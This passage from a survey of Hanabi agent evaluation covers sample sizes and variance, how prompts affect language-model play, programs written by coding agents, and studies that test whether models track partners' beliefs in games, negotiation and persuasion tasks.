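Seat order matters in Hanabi. The first player has to act before anyone has given a hint, and the player who draws the last card gets one more turn after everyone else has taken theirs. Bard and colleagues therefore chose the starting player at random in each cross-play game. PettingZoo leaves random starting players off by default. If the tested agent always starts, its score includes any advantage or disadvantage of going first.

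Luck in the deal is a larger source of noise, which researchers can reduce by giving every agent the same shuffled decks. In the Essex experiment, every program played the same 200 random seeds, and each seed fixed the tested program's seat. Canaan and colleagues also gave all their candidates the same seats and decks.

The benefit depends on how closely the two agents' scores move together from deck to deck. If both have a standard deviation *s*, a measure of how much scores vary between games, and the correlation between their scores on the same deck is ρ, the standard error of the difference after *n* games each is

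*s* × √(2(1 − ρ) / *n*)

If two teams play the same decks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them takes half as many games as it would with separate decks. The correlation may be weaker in practice, because once the teams make different moves, the same cards reach different players at different times.

Repeating a deck, as the Essex researchers did, is less useful than dealing a new one. In *An implementation of Hanabi in Java*, Walton-Rivers and Williams set two repeats as the default and recommend this for programs that make random choices. When no player chooses at random, the second game is an exact copy of the first, and counting both makes the result look more precise than it is.

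### Ten games or a thousand

Bard and colleagues ask researchers to test each agent in at least 1,000 games and to raise that number as the differences between agents shrink. The standard error of an average over *n* games is *s*/√*n*. Rainbow's two-player average had a standard error of 0.11 over 1,000 games, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. For two agents that play separate decks, a difference stands out from chance at the usual 95% level if it is larger than

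1.96 × *s* × √(2 / *n*)

| Games per agent | Smallest difference that stands out, with *s* = 3.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 |

Even these figures are optimistic. If the true difference is exactly 0.3 points, a test with 1,000 games per agent will detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many games.

Measuring teams that sometimes lose all their lives takes far more games under strict scoring, because their scores jump between zero and the high teens. Scores for the human pairs on hanab.live had a standard deviation of 9.6, so a comparison with 1,000 games per group would only detect differences of more than about 0.8 points.

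Slow agents rarely play that many games. At 60 turns per game and ten seconds per turn, 1,000 games take a week. Goodman tested his search program in 200 games at one second per move and 100 games at ten seconds, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3. In one two-player version, the extra time raised the average score from 20.4 to 20.6, which could easily be chance. In a three-player version with better playouts, the average rose from 20.8 to 22.0, which is unlikely to be chance.

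Sudhakar and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each of their trained teams but only three for each test of o3-mini, an OpenAI language model. It averaged 7.66 points with a one-line prompt and 12.0 with a longer prompt full of advice. The published averages and errors match scores of 12, 11 and 0 with the short prompt, where the 0 is a game that bombed out with 4 points, and scores of 11, 12 and 13 with the long one. That one lost game therefore accounts for most of the apparent benefit of the longer prompt.

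### The best run and the typical run

A learning program's score also depends on chance during training. Bard and colleagues recommend plotting the progress of every run, but they give the average score of only the best one. They also trained 50 two-player ACHA programs with identical settings, and about a third stalled below 15 points, compared with the 22.73 in the table. If one run in three stalls, a researcher who trains three programs and reports only the best will hide the problem 96% of the time, because it shows only when all three stall.

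The best run is a fair measure of how well a method can play, but someone who plans to train an agent once needs to know the method's typical result.

Luck also tends to inflate the highest score among several runs. If ten runs produce equally good agents and each plays ten games, the best of the ten averages will typically be about 1.7 points too high. With 1,000 games each, the excess falls to about 0.17. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the agent on one set of games and reporting its score on another. Canaan and colleagues noticed that the score of an unchanged rule list varied from one round of evolution to the next. They retested their ten best lists and based the final figures on at least 8,000 games per list.

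More games cannot make up for too few training runs. If *r* is the standard deviation between runs, and a researcher trains R runs and tests each in *n* games, the standard error of the method's average is

√(*r*² / R + *s*² / (R × *n*))

With three runs, *r* = 2 and *s* = 3.5, raising the number of games per run from 10 to 1,000 lowers the standard error only from 1.32 to 1.16. Sudhakar and colleagues used three runs per method and 1,000 games per team, so their results estimate how well particular agents play much more precisely than how well the methods work.

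ACHA scored two points higher than Rainbow in two-player games, but it trained for 20 billion turns and Rainbow for 100 million, so the lead is weak evidence that ACHA learns better. Bard and colleagues propose comparing programs limited to 100 million turns separately from programs with no limit.

### What to report

Readers can compare two Hanabi studies only if both give the following details:

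- the number of players and cards per hand, with a separate score for each team size
- the score for a bomb-out, how often bomb-outs happened, and any changes to the rules on hints and discards
- what the agent receives on each turn, including any record of past hints about its own and its partner's cards, and any advice in a language model's prompt
- who fills the other seats, whether they are copies of one partner, and how well those partners play without the tested agent
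- how the researchers chose the seats and the starting player, and whether all agents played the same decks
- the number of games, the number of different decks and the standard deviation of the scores
- the number of training runs, the score of each, and how the researchers picked any run they single out
- the amount of training and the thinking time per move

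## Language models as players

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can play Hanabi without any training in the game. On each turn, the researchers' software describes the position in words and the model writes back a move. The wording of the description affects the score because it determines what the model must remember and work out for itself.

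### Turning a position into text

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning tasks and several games, including Hanabi. On each turn, the prompt (the text given to the model) described the position, gave the relevant history and listed the legal moves. A model that answered with an illegal move could try again up to ten times, after which it lost the game.

In an example from Ramesh and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini had the last turn of a two-player game. The prompt listed the lives, the hint tokens, the stacks, the discard pile and the partner's hand. It described o4-mini's own hand as two unknown cards, a 3, a blue 2 and another unknown card, and ended with 17 numbered moves. The blue stack was at 1, so o4-mini played the blue 2 and raised the score from 12 to 13. It also explained its choice and rated every legal move from −1 to 1.

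A game takes about 60 turns, and each turn is a separate request. The model has no memory of earlier turns unless the researchers put them in the prompt.

### Seventeen models and three prompts

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ramesh and colleagues presented the largest comparison of language models at Hanabi so far. They tested 17 models from eight companies, most of them released in 2025, with copies of the same model in every seat of a game. Each model played the same ten decks at each team size from two to five players, for 40 games per prompt. These models are several generations older than today's best, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would play.

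The researchers wrote three prompts, named after Sherlock Holmes characters. The minimal prompt (Watson) gives the position and any colour or number that a hint has directly named for a card, including the cards in teammates' hands. Without this information about teammates' cards, models kept repeating hints.

The assisted prompt (Sherlock) adds the software's deductions. If a player tells Bob that his second card is red, the minimal prompt shows that card as red, while the assisted prompt also shows that his first card is not red. The assisted prompt includes the rules, advice on strategy and an instruction to calculate the probabilities of unknown cards.

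With the notebook prompt (Mycroft), the model rather than the software has to deduce what each player knows about each card and write it down. On its next turn, the model gets back its notes, the previous position and its earlier reasoning.

| | Minimal | Assisted | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own cards | Direct hints | Every remaining possibility | Direct hints |
| What teammates know | Direct hints | Every remaining possibility | Nothing beyond the model's own notes |
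| Moves since the model's last turn | No | No | Yes |

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, generally averaged more than 13 points even with the minimal prompt, while the others averaged less than 10. The assisted prompt usually raised the reasoning models' scores, by 4.4 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.6 for o4-mini.

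The same prompt lowered the scores of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points and Grok-3 lost 3.9. Ramesh and colleagues found that these models could follow simple rules, such as always playing a safe card, but struggled when they had to calculate probabilities, and often lost all their lives early. Some errors did not involve reasoning about teammates. One model played a green 5 on a green stack that had reached 2 and predicted that it would gain three points.

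The prompt also changed how the models played. With the minimal prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team had run out of hint tokens, but with the assisted prompt it discarded more freely. A model's score therefore reflects the prompt as well as the model.

### Five players and a single deal

To find out which parts of a prompt mattered, Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play the same five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. One was the prompt from SPIN-Bench, which also lists the software's deductions.

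| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench without the deductions | 15.4 |
| Assisted | 16.1 |

Grok-3-mini scored 0.9 points higher without the list of what each card could still be. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the model was not using the list well, but the difference may also be due to chance. If the standard deviation between runs were 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages of ten runs would be 1.5 × √(2/10), or about 0.7 points.

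Without one game that ended with 3 points, the minimal prompt's average would be 13.2. The assisted prompt adds several things to the SPIN-Bench prompt, including the instruction to calculate probabilities, the number of copies of each card and a warning about the final round, so the experiment does not show which of them helped. All the runs used the same deck, and another deck might produce a different ranking.

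### Bookkeeping and partner modelling

Ramesh and colleagues tried the notebook prompt on four of the best reasoning models. Compared with the assisted prompt, the average score fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the models' scores varied as much as Rainbow's, with a standard deviation of 3.5, two averages of 40 games would have to differ by about 1.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The 3.7-point drops are therefore convincing, while o3 may have lost little or nothing.

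The researchers also had o4-mini compare the notes from some five-player games with the software's correct deductions. It rated Grok-3-mini's notes 0.46 overall and its own 0.25, which matches the order of the drops. An ordinary program could have counted the errors exactly, without relying on a model's judgement.

These drops measure how well a model keeps track of what past hints literally imply, rather than how well it understands what a teammate intends. The note-taking instructions in the notebook prompt cover only literal deductions, such as ruling out red for each card that a red hint left unmarked.

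The assisted prompt removes most of this work, but it is limited as a test of whether a model understands its partner because it leaves out evidence that a player would need. In the earlier example, Alice's decision about her red card depended on why Bob had marked it. A model in Alice's position can see that the card is red, but not whether Bob marked it a moment ago or ten turns ago, or what else he could have hinted at the time. The prompt also includes an instruction to calculate probabilities by counting the cards the model cannot see, which gives Alice a 30% chance that her card is a playable red 1, instead of the 79% she gets by considering Bob's habits.

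The notebook prompt does list the recent moves, so a model could use them to infer why Bob chose that hint. But its score also depends on the accuracy of its notes, so a low score could come from poor notes or poor partner modelling. A cleaner test of partner modelling would give the model both the software's deductions and a full list of moves.

Ramesh and colleagues came close to this in a side experiment, where five copies of a model studied the position from different angles and a sixth chose the move. The "history" agent, one of the five, received the past moves and had to explain what each player was trying to achieve. For example, if a teammate marks Alice's yellow card instead of one in someone else's hand, the agent might infer that Alice's is the one to play now.

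With the minimal prompt, the history agent produced generic remarks that the deciding copy ignored. The assisted prompt added examples that encouraged it to speculate. In two-player games, its guesses made the scores erratic, with one game reaching 23 points and a few ending below 10, and the researchers dropped the history agent for that team size. In five-player games, the whole group averaged 0.8 points more than a simpler method in which the model chose among five of its own answers. The researchers did not report five-player results without the history agent, so it is unclear whether its guesses about intentions contributed to the gain.

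The models' written reasoning can directly expose a mistake about a partner. Qwen3-4B, a small model, opened a two-player game in which its teammate held two 1s and had received no hints. The model decided that hinting at the 1s would be redundant because the teammate already knew about them. In effect, it assumed that the teammate could see the same cards it did. Ramesh and colleagues then trained it to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini. In the same position, the trained model reasoned that its teammate could not identify the 1s and hinted at them, and the teammate played one on the next turn.

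Such explanations are useful evidence, but an imitator can learn to produce the right explanation along with the right move. Models in the main study also sometimes gave their highest rating to a move they did not choose.

### DeepSeek R1's two scores

Yao and colleagues reported that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, averaged 6.0 points with two players, 16.0 with three, 11.3 with four and 13.0 with five. They took such uneven scores as a sign of insufficient strategic reasoning. Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 for the same model with two players and a simple prompt. In SPIN-Bench's table, 6.0 puts R1 below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, while 14.2 would put it second only to OpenAI's o1.

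Both studies let teams keep their points after a bomb-out, so the scoring rule does not explain the gap. The prompt wording probably doesn't either, since the SPIN-Bench prompt did better than the minimal one in the five-player trial, though with a different model.

The number of games may have affected the scores. Ramesh and colleagues point out that SPIN-Bench does not report how many games or decks it used. Its averages are consistent with very few games. All four of o1's scores are multiples of 0.2, as averages over five games would be. R1's 11.3 is not, but three games totaling 34 points would give that average. With so few games, one early bomb-out can lower an average by several points.

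Another possible cause is how each study handled unusable answers. In SPIN-Bench, a model lost the game if it kept giving illegal moves. Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they recommend repeating the request until the model gives a valid move, or restoring the game and continuing. Formatting errors could therefore end a game in one study and have no effect on the result in the other. Neither paper establishes the cause, but both tested the same R1 model.

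### One strong player in a weaker team

Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams that mixed two models, using the notebook prompt. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini averaged between those two scores. In five-player games, having one Grok-3-mini on the team raised the score by about 1.7 points.

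Learning agents from different training runs often score far worse together than with copies of themselves, because each run develops its own conventions. The language models had not trained together at Hanabi, so they had no conflicting conventions of this kind. They probably relied on the literal content of hints and on ideas about good play from the ordinary text both were trained on.

The result resembles the Essex experiment, where a stronger rule-based program in one seat also raised the team's score. As with cross-play between runs, an in-between score suggests that the two models' habits were compatible but does not show that either worked out how the other was playing. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary.

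### Programs written by language models

In November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* described a different use of language models, in which a coding agent writes a program to play two-player Hanabi. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run code. The researchers gave the agent the rules, a description of what each player observes, and up to two hours to write the program. It could test drafts by having them play with copies of themselves, but it had no internet access and could not read the simulator's code.

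The instructions told the agent to write a program that would play well with independently written partners and warned it against private conventions. Each model did this six times, each time from scratch and with a differently worded prompt. The finished program then played without further calls to the model, so the scores below are the program's. The model had to anticipate, before any game began, what an unknown partner might do.

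Testing this way also takes far fewer resources. Each pairing played 1,024 games, compared with ten games for each team size in the study of 17 models. A game scored zero if the team lost all its lives. In a second condition, the agents also received a written guide to the first level of the H-Group conventions.

| Program written by | Written conventions | With itself | With other runs | With the human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
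|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
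| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

GPT-5.6 Sol without written conventions had the highest self-play score, 21.93. Its programs also had the largest gap between self-play and cross-play, and the lowest score with the Will-Hanabi bot. Testing drafts only against copies of themselves seems to have led Sol towards habits that other programs did not share, despite the warning.

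A written guide to conventions raised all four models' scores with the Will-Hanabi bot, by 5.4 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.1 for Sol. With the guide, Fable's programs came within a point of the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. With the human proxies, the guide helped the two OpenAI models and slightly hurt the two Claude models. It describes the same level of the conventions that the bot follows, while the proxies learned from people who also used other parts of the system.

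The guide had mixed effects on programs written by three weaker models. Their self-play averages all fell, from 13.82 to 1.54 for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 16.80 to 11.47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 16.76 to 11.40 for GPT-5.5. A program that applies a convention incorrectly will play the wrong cards, and under strict scoring three such mistakes reduce the team's score to zero. When the programs played with the Will-Hanabi bot, however, the guide raised Sonnet's average from 6.02 to 12.79 and GPT-5.5's from 7.13 to 10.05, while Luna's stayed below 2.

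### Partner models in the code

Researchers can read a program's code to check whether it contains a model of its partner. One of Fable's programs, written without the guide, treats a card its partner has marked as probably playable. If a marked card fails, the program gives later hints less weight, and after two failures it uses only their literal content. This is a simple way to adapt to an unfamiliar partner within a single game.

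The same program predicts which card its partner will discard next and how each possible hint would change that choice. It scores a hint higher if the hint moves the predicted discard away from an important card. A program by GPT-6 Astra, written with the guide, estimates what its partner believes about its cards and checks the estimate against the cards the partner holds. If the two conflict, the program falls back on the literal content of the hints. SmartBot had no such safeguard and crashed when its partners broke its assumptions.

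Without the guide, the four models' programs averaged between 19.69 and 21.93 when playing with copies of themselves. Hu and colleagues' literal-content program averaged 20.92, so these scores alone would not have shown that the models' programs interpret their partners' choices.

The finesse, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play an unmarked card, depended almost entirely on the written guide. In three-player games, a simple finesse was possible on about 0.4% of turns, or roughly once in four games. With the guide, Astra's programs gave the hint in 43% of those cases, and the teammates completed the move in 32%. Without it, they gave the hint in 0.35% of cases and never completed the move. Astra's programs seem to have followed a rule for the finesse rather than worked it out by reasoning about what teammates would believe.

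### Hybrid policies

Programs written by coding agents scored lower with themselves than the best neural networks, which average above 24. The researchers suspect that it is hard to write code that updates its beliefs properly over a long game. They therefore trained networks by self-play and added a penalty for departing from a coding agent's program:

total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × (−log *p*)

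Here *p* is the probability the network gives to the move the program would make. At *p* = 0.9, the penalty adds about 0.02 to the loss, and at *p* = 0.1 it adds about 0.46. The network can still choose a different move if self-play favors that move strongly enough. The researchers used IPPO with a large entropy bonus, along with programs written with the guide.

| Network | With itself | With other runs | With the human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
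|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large entropy bonus alone | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Hybrid with Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid with Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The hybrids lost about 0.2 points in self-play and gained more than 17 with the bot. Different good sets of conventions score almost the same in self-play, so a small push was enough to steer the network towards the bot's set. Both hybrids also scored more with the bot than the bot scores with itself. Their policies are still fixed, and they play well with the bot because they learned a suitable convention in advance.

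### What the models already knew

Language models may have learned about Hanabi in training. The H-Group conventions are public, so a coding agent that receives no guide may still know some of them. The researchers tested this with 12 questions about the conventions and 12 worked examples, and another model graded the answers. One question asked what "chop" means. The chop is the oldest card that no hint has marked, which a player normally discards next.

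The models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions but only 42% to 75% for applying them. In one example, the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, the yellow stack 4 and the purple stack 2. Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is a 4, and he takes the hint as a request to play it. The correct answer is that the card is a red, green or blue 4, because no other 4 can be played.

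GPT-5.6 Sol recalled the conventions nearly as well as the other models but scored lowest on the worked examples. Without the guide, its programs also did worst with the Will-Hanabi bot. The two results may be related, but the quiz covered only four models, and it tested Claude Opus 5.5, whereas the table above includes programs by Claude Opus 5 instead.

Astra wrote a competent Hanabi player without much practice. When it had to write a program in a single reply, without being able to run it, the program averaged 19.23 points playing with itself, compared with 19.69 after testing and revision. Sol's programs improved more, from 17.45 to 21.93. Astra evidently started with most of the understanding of Hanabi that its final programs contained, though some of this could be general programming skill.

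### Contamination or common ground

In most benchmarks, earlier exposure to the answers is contamination, because it raises the score without improving the ability being tested. To avoid one form of this, Ramesh and colleagues tested their trained version of Qwen3-4B on new decks, since its training data came from the ten standard ones. They have since published games played on the standard decks, so future models may already have seen them.

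Knowledge of conventions is a harder case. If the goal is an agent that can join the players on hanab.live, it makes sense for the agent to learn their public guide, as a new human player would. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* makes the related argument that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they cooperate with strangers. For an agent with this goal, shared training data provides that understanding.

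Already knowing the playing conventions is a confound in a test of whether an agent can work out what an unfamiliar partner means. A program that already knows that its partner will discard the oldest unmarked card next does not need to infer this from the partner's behaviour. Cross-play between runs does not remove the problem, because two runs of Astra start from the same trained model, as if one programmer had written the program twice, whereas two runs of IPPO start from different random networks. Pairing programs written by models from different companies is a stronger check, and Astra's and Fable's programs worked together best, but both models may have learned from many of the same web pages.

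Memory does not account for all of the models' performance. The written guide raised the four strongest models' scores with the Will-Hanabi bot by 5.4 to 11.1 points, so without it they either did not know or could not apply some of what it contains. In the cooking game Overcooked V2, Astra could not name any of the six kitchens in the benchmark, yet it wrote programs that cooperated better across runs than those from earlier methods.

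To test whether an agent can apply conventions it reads about, rather than recall ones it already knows, a researcher could invent a new set, give the agent a written description of them, and pair its program with a bot that follows them. To test whether the program can learn from its partner, the researcher could instead withhold the description and let the program watch the bot play a few games first.

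## Measuring what a player believes about its partner

A Hanabi score depends on card play, memory and luck as well as on agent modelling, so researchers also test a player's model of its partner directly. They ask the player what its partner is thinking, compare its forecast of the partner's next move with the actual move, give it a different partner, or show it what the partner believes and see how much its play improves. Much of this work uses games simpler than Hanabi, in which the researcher knows exactly what the other player believes.

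### Asking for the reason behind a hint

In *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), five copies of one language model play Hanabi. When one player, Alice, gives a hint to another, Bob, she writes down her reason and how she expects him to interpret it. On his turn, Bob writes down why he thinks she gave the hint. After the game, another language model, which the paper does not name, compares these statements and gives two grades from 0 to 10. The first-order grade measures how well Bob's interpretation matches Alice's reason, and the second-order grade measures how well Alice's prediction matches Bob's interpretation.

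Suppose Alice marks Bob's yellow card to tell him he can play it, and predicts that he will understand. If Bob instead thinks she wants him to keep the card, both players get low grades. Bob's carelessness can therefore lower Alice's grade as well as his own.

Liang and colleagues tested 14 models in 30 to 50 games each. Every model received a higher first-order than second-order grade. DeepSeek R1, for example, received 87 and 68 out of 100. Across the models, the game score correlated more strongly with the first-order grade (0.76) than with the second-order grade (0.58). The researchers conclude that interpreting a partner's reasons accurately matters more for cooperation than higher-order reasoning.

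The data give this conclusion little support. With only 14 models, a gap this large would appear about 11% of the time even if both grades were equally related to the game score. General ability may also explain both correlations, since a model that understands the rules and writes clear explanations will probably do well on both grades and in the game. The two grades correlate at 0.84.

The game scores also fall into two groups, with six models averaging less than 2 points out of 25 and the other eight averaging between 4.9 and 7.5. Among those eight, the published ranking reverses, and the second-order grade correlates more strongly with game score (0.76) than the first-order grade does (0.60). Eight models are too few to show that second-order reasoning matters more, but the published ranking evidently depends on the six models that could hardly play.

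The best model, DeepSeek R1, averaged only 7.5 points, compared with 13.0 for five players in SPIN-Bench. The prompt may partly explain the low score, because it showed five-card hands instead of four and told players to name a number from 0 to 4 in their hints, although the cards run from 1 to 5.

An experiment could test the conclusion more directly by showing Alice's written reason to Bob in half the games. The difference in score would show how much that model gains from better interpretation.

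Bob may also earn a high grade by assuming that Alice thinks as he does, which is safe when she is a copy of him. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested for this habit. Pairs of language models negotiated over five issues, and each model had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. The researchers then gave the transcript to a model that had not taken part, which had its own table of points, and asked it which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. It named the right issue 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when its table was inverted. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference came from that model's own table.

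The negotiators also had to say what their partner believed about them. Their answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Two players who read the same conversation can make the same mistake, which would raise a second-order score like the one in LLM-Hanabi.

### Conventions with a known answer

Alice's written reason may differ from what led her to give the hint, so it is an unreliable answer key. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, solve this problem by giving each Hanabi player one of two secret conventions. Under the first, a colour hint means "play the newest card it marks" and a number hint means "keep these cards". The second reverses these meanings. Players must use the recipient's convention when giving a hint. Five language models read transcripts of the first two rounds of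 four-player games and named each player's convention.

Some players had already received a hint, so their next moves gave evidence of how they read it. For these players, the models' accuracy ranged from 68% for GPT-5.4-mini to 89% for Claude Opus 5.5. For players who had received no hint, the models mostly answered "A", the label of the convention listed first in the prompt. That guess is right about half the time, so a test that mixes the two groups gives credit for guessing.

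How accurate a model needs to be depends on what its mistakes cost. A team that gives only hints that are safe under both conventions scores between 11.1 and 13.2 points, and a team that knows every convention scores between 18.3 and 20.0. Beaumaster and Schrater put these teams at 0 and 1 on a scale of benefit. If a player's beliefs are right with probability *a*, and a wrong belief contributes ℓ where a right one contributes 1, the benefit is

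*a* + (1 − *a*)ℓ

When ℓ is negative, the benefit is zero at the break-even accuracy, *a* = |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|). If a wrong belief does as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even accuracy is 50%. If it does three times as much harm, the break-even accuracy is 75%. In simulated Hanabi games with random errors, the break-even accuracy was 62% for a team with five lives and 85% for a team with one. A player who is right 75% of the time would therefore help the first team and hurt the second.

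Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Three copies of Opus 5.5 all misread the same teammate 9% of the time, even when that teammate had received a hint. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.15%. When one player misreads a teammate, another can still save that teammate's important cards, but not if everyone misreads the teammate in the same way. One model's accuracy therefore overstates how well a team of its copies will do.

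Researchers can also test a player with single positions that have one right answer. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph (2026)* describes six Hanabi scenarios that each isolate one kind of inference. In one, the player has to recognise a finesse and hold back a card. In another, no finesse is under way, so a model that always expects one will fail.

### Winning without an accurate forecast

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates winning from modelling the opponent by having a language model play repeated hide-and-seek against programs. In each of 50 rounds, both players simultaneously choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. Some of the programs follow simple habits, such as repeating a choice that has just won. Others keep an explicit belief about what the language model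 will do next, and the more advanced of these also model how it learns.

The researchers can read each program's belief and its probability of choosing either option at any moment. They can therefore separately measure how many points the language model earns, how accurately it forecasts the opponent's choice and how accurately it reports the opponent's belief.

The three scores can differ because the best move depends only on which option is more likely. If the opponent chooses the first option with probability 0.55, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same move.

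Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker against one of the more advanced programs. After training on examples of good moves, it gained 2.3 points per match. A second version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next move, improved at the game too, but its forecasts of the opponent's choices were less accurate than always answering 50% (mean squared error of 0.131 versus 0.052). The forecast check covered only six short matches.

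A stronger model, GPT-5.4, had a similar weakness. Xie and colleagues gave it records of past rounds and asked what the opponent believed. Its reports had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the error from always answering 50% (0.013). It chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%), and in 52 (96.3%) when the researchers replaced its reported belief with the opponent's true one. True beliefs also led to better choices than shuffled ones, so the improvement came from the belief's content and not just from having a number in the prompt.

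Given the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 also calculated the probability of the next choice almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases, but it had difficulty inferring the belief from the record. A predictor trained on other games against these opponents had a forecast error of 0.019 on the same records, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, so the records contained information that GPT-5.4 did not use.

Accurate forecasts do not guarantee good play either. In *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same choice. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move 96.8% of the time, but averaged 0.97 points per round less than the best possible play, about the same as choosing at random. A simple program that counted the opponent's past moves predicted the next one 97.4% of the time and averaged only 0.08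 points per round less than the best possible play.

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. Llama 2 is an old model, and current ones may not make this mistake. But the counting program still shows that a player can predict its opponent almost perfectly without any idea of what the opponent thinks.

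### Beyond the Sally-Anne story

Many tests of theory of mind use a story from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. A language model may have seen many versions of this story in training. It can also get the right answer by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing a belief to Sally.

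Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replace the question with a choice. They use a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. Two copies of a model each receive a profession, such as tailor or surgeon, see the same four words, and win only if they choose the same one. The best word depends on what the players know about each other.

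| Who knows the other's profession | Best word from *bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches* |
|---|---|
| Both players | stitches, which suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel, because the surgeon can only go by her own profession |
| Neither player | bicycle, which favours neither profession |

In the second case, the tailor has to set aside both his own word and the one they share, because the surgeon does not know he is a tailor. A model can learn the answer to the Sally-Anne story along with its plot. Here, the words stay the same but the answer depends on what each player knows, and the model has to act on its reasoning.

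Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the best word in nearly all games where at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models succeeded in 20% to 30% of games when only one player knew. When neither player knew, most models nearly always failed, though prompting them to think about the other player's knowledge raised the success rate of many to between 10% and 30%. Two players choosing at random would both pick the best word about 6% of the time. In some failed games, the models correctly described what both players knew and still chose the wrong word.

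Gemini 3.1 Pro may spot the intended associations more easily than other models because it also wrote the word lists. When only the tailor knows, the surgeon can succeed by picking her own word without thinking about him, so only the tailor's choice tests whether a player models its partner. When both know, a player can look for the word that fits both professions. A model therefore needs to do well in all three cases before its score is good evidence that it tracks what each player knows.

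Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne task by having the model create a belief rather than infer one. For example, the model might have to move people and objects between rooms so that Sally believes the marble is in the basket when it is really in the box. For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had been achieved and asked questions about it.

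GPT-5 reached the goal in about 80% of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, and it was the only model to beat the human participants. It succeeded in 82% of the tasks where it had answered the questions correctly and 73% of those where it had answered them incorrectly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. A model's answers to questions about beliefs therefore only roughly predicted whether it could bring those beliefs about.

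### Showing or concealing the partner's mind

A player may do badly with a partner because it failed to infer what the partner thinks or because it failed to use what it knew. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running one task in two versions. A persuader has to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by telling it facts about the proposals' effects. In the revealed version, the persuader sees what the target knows and values. In the hidden version, it has to find out by asking. Everything else stays the same, so the gap between the two success rates measures how much the persuader's success drops when it has to find out for itself.

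In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its values and the facts it knew. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. The researchers designed the task so that revealing two particular facts would persuade the target, but revealing every fact would lead it to choose a different proposal. In two later experiments, the targets were people, who either played an assigned role or used their own values.

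| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the target was the program, OpenAI's o3 could choose the right facts if it knew the target's mental state, but did no better than chance if it had to find this out itself. It asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for the human persuaders, and revealed 5.3 facts, compared with their 2.5.

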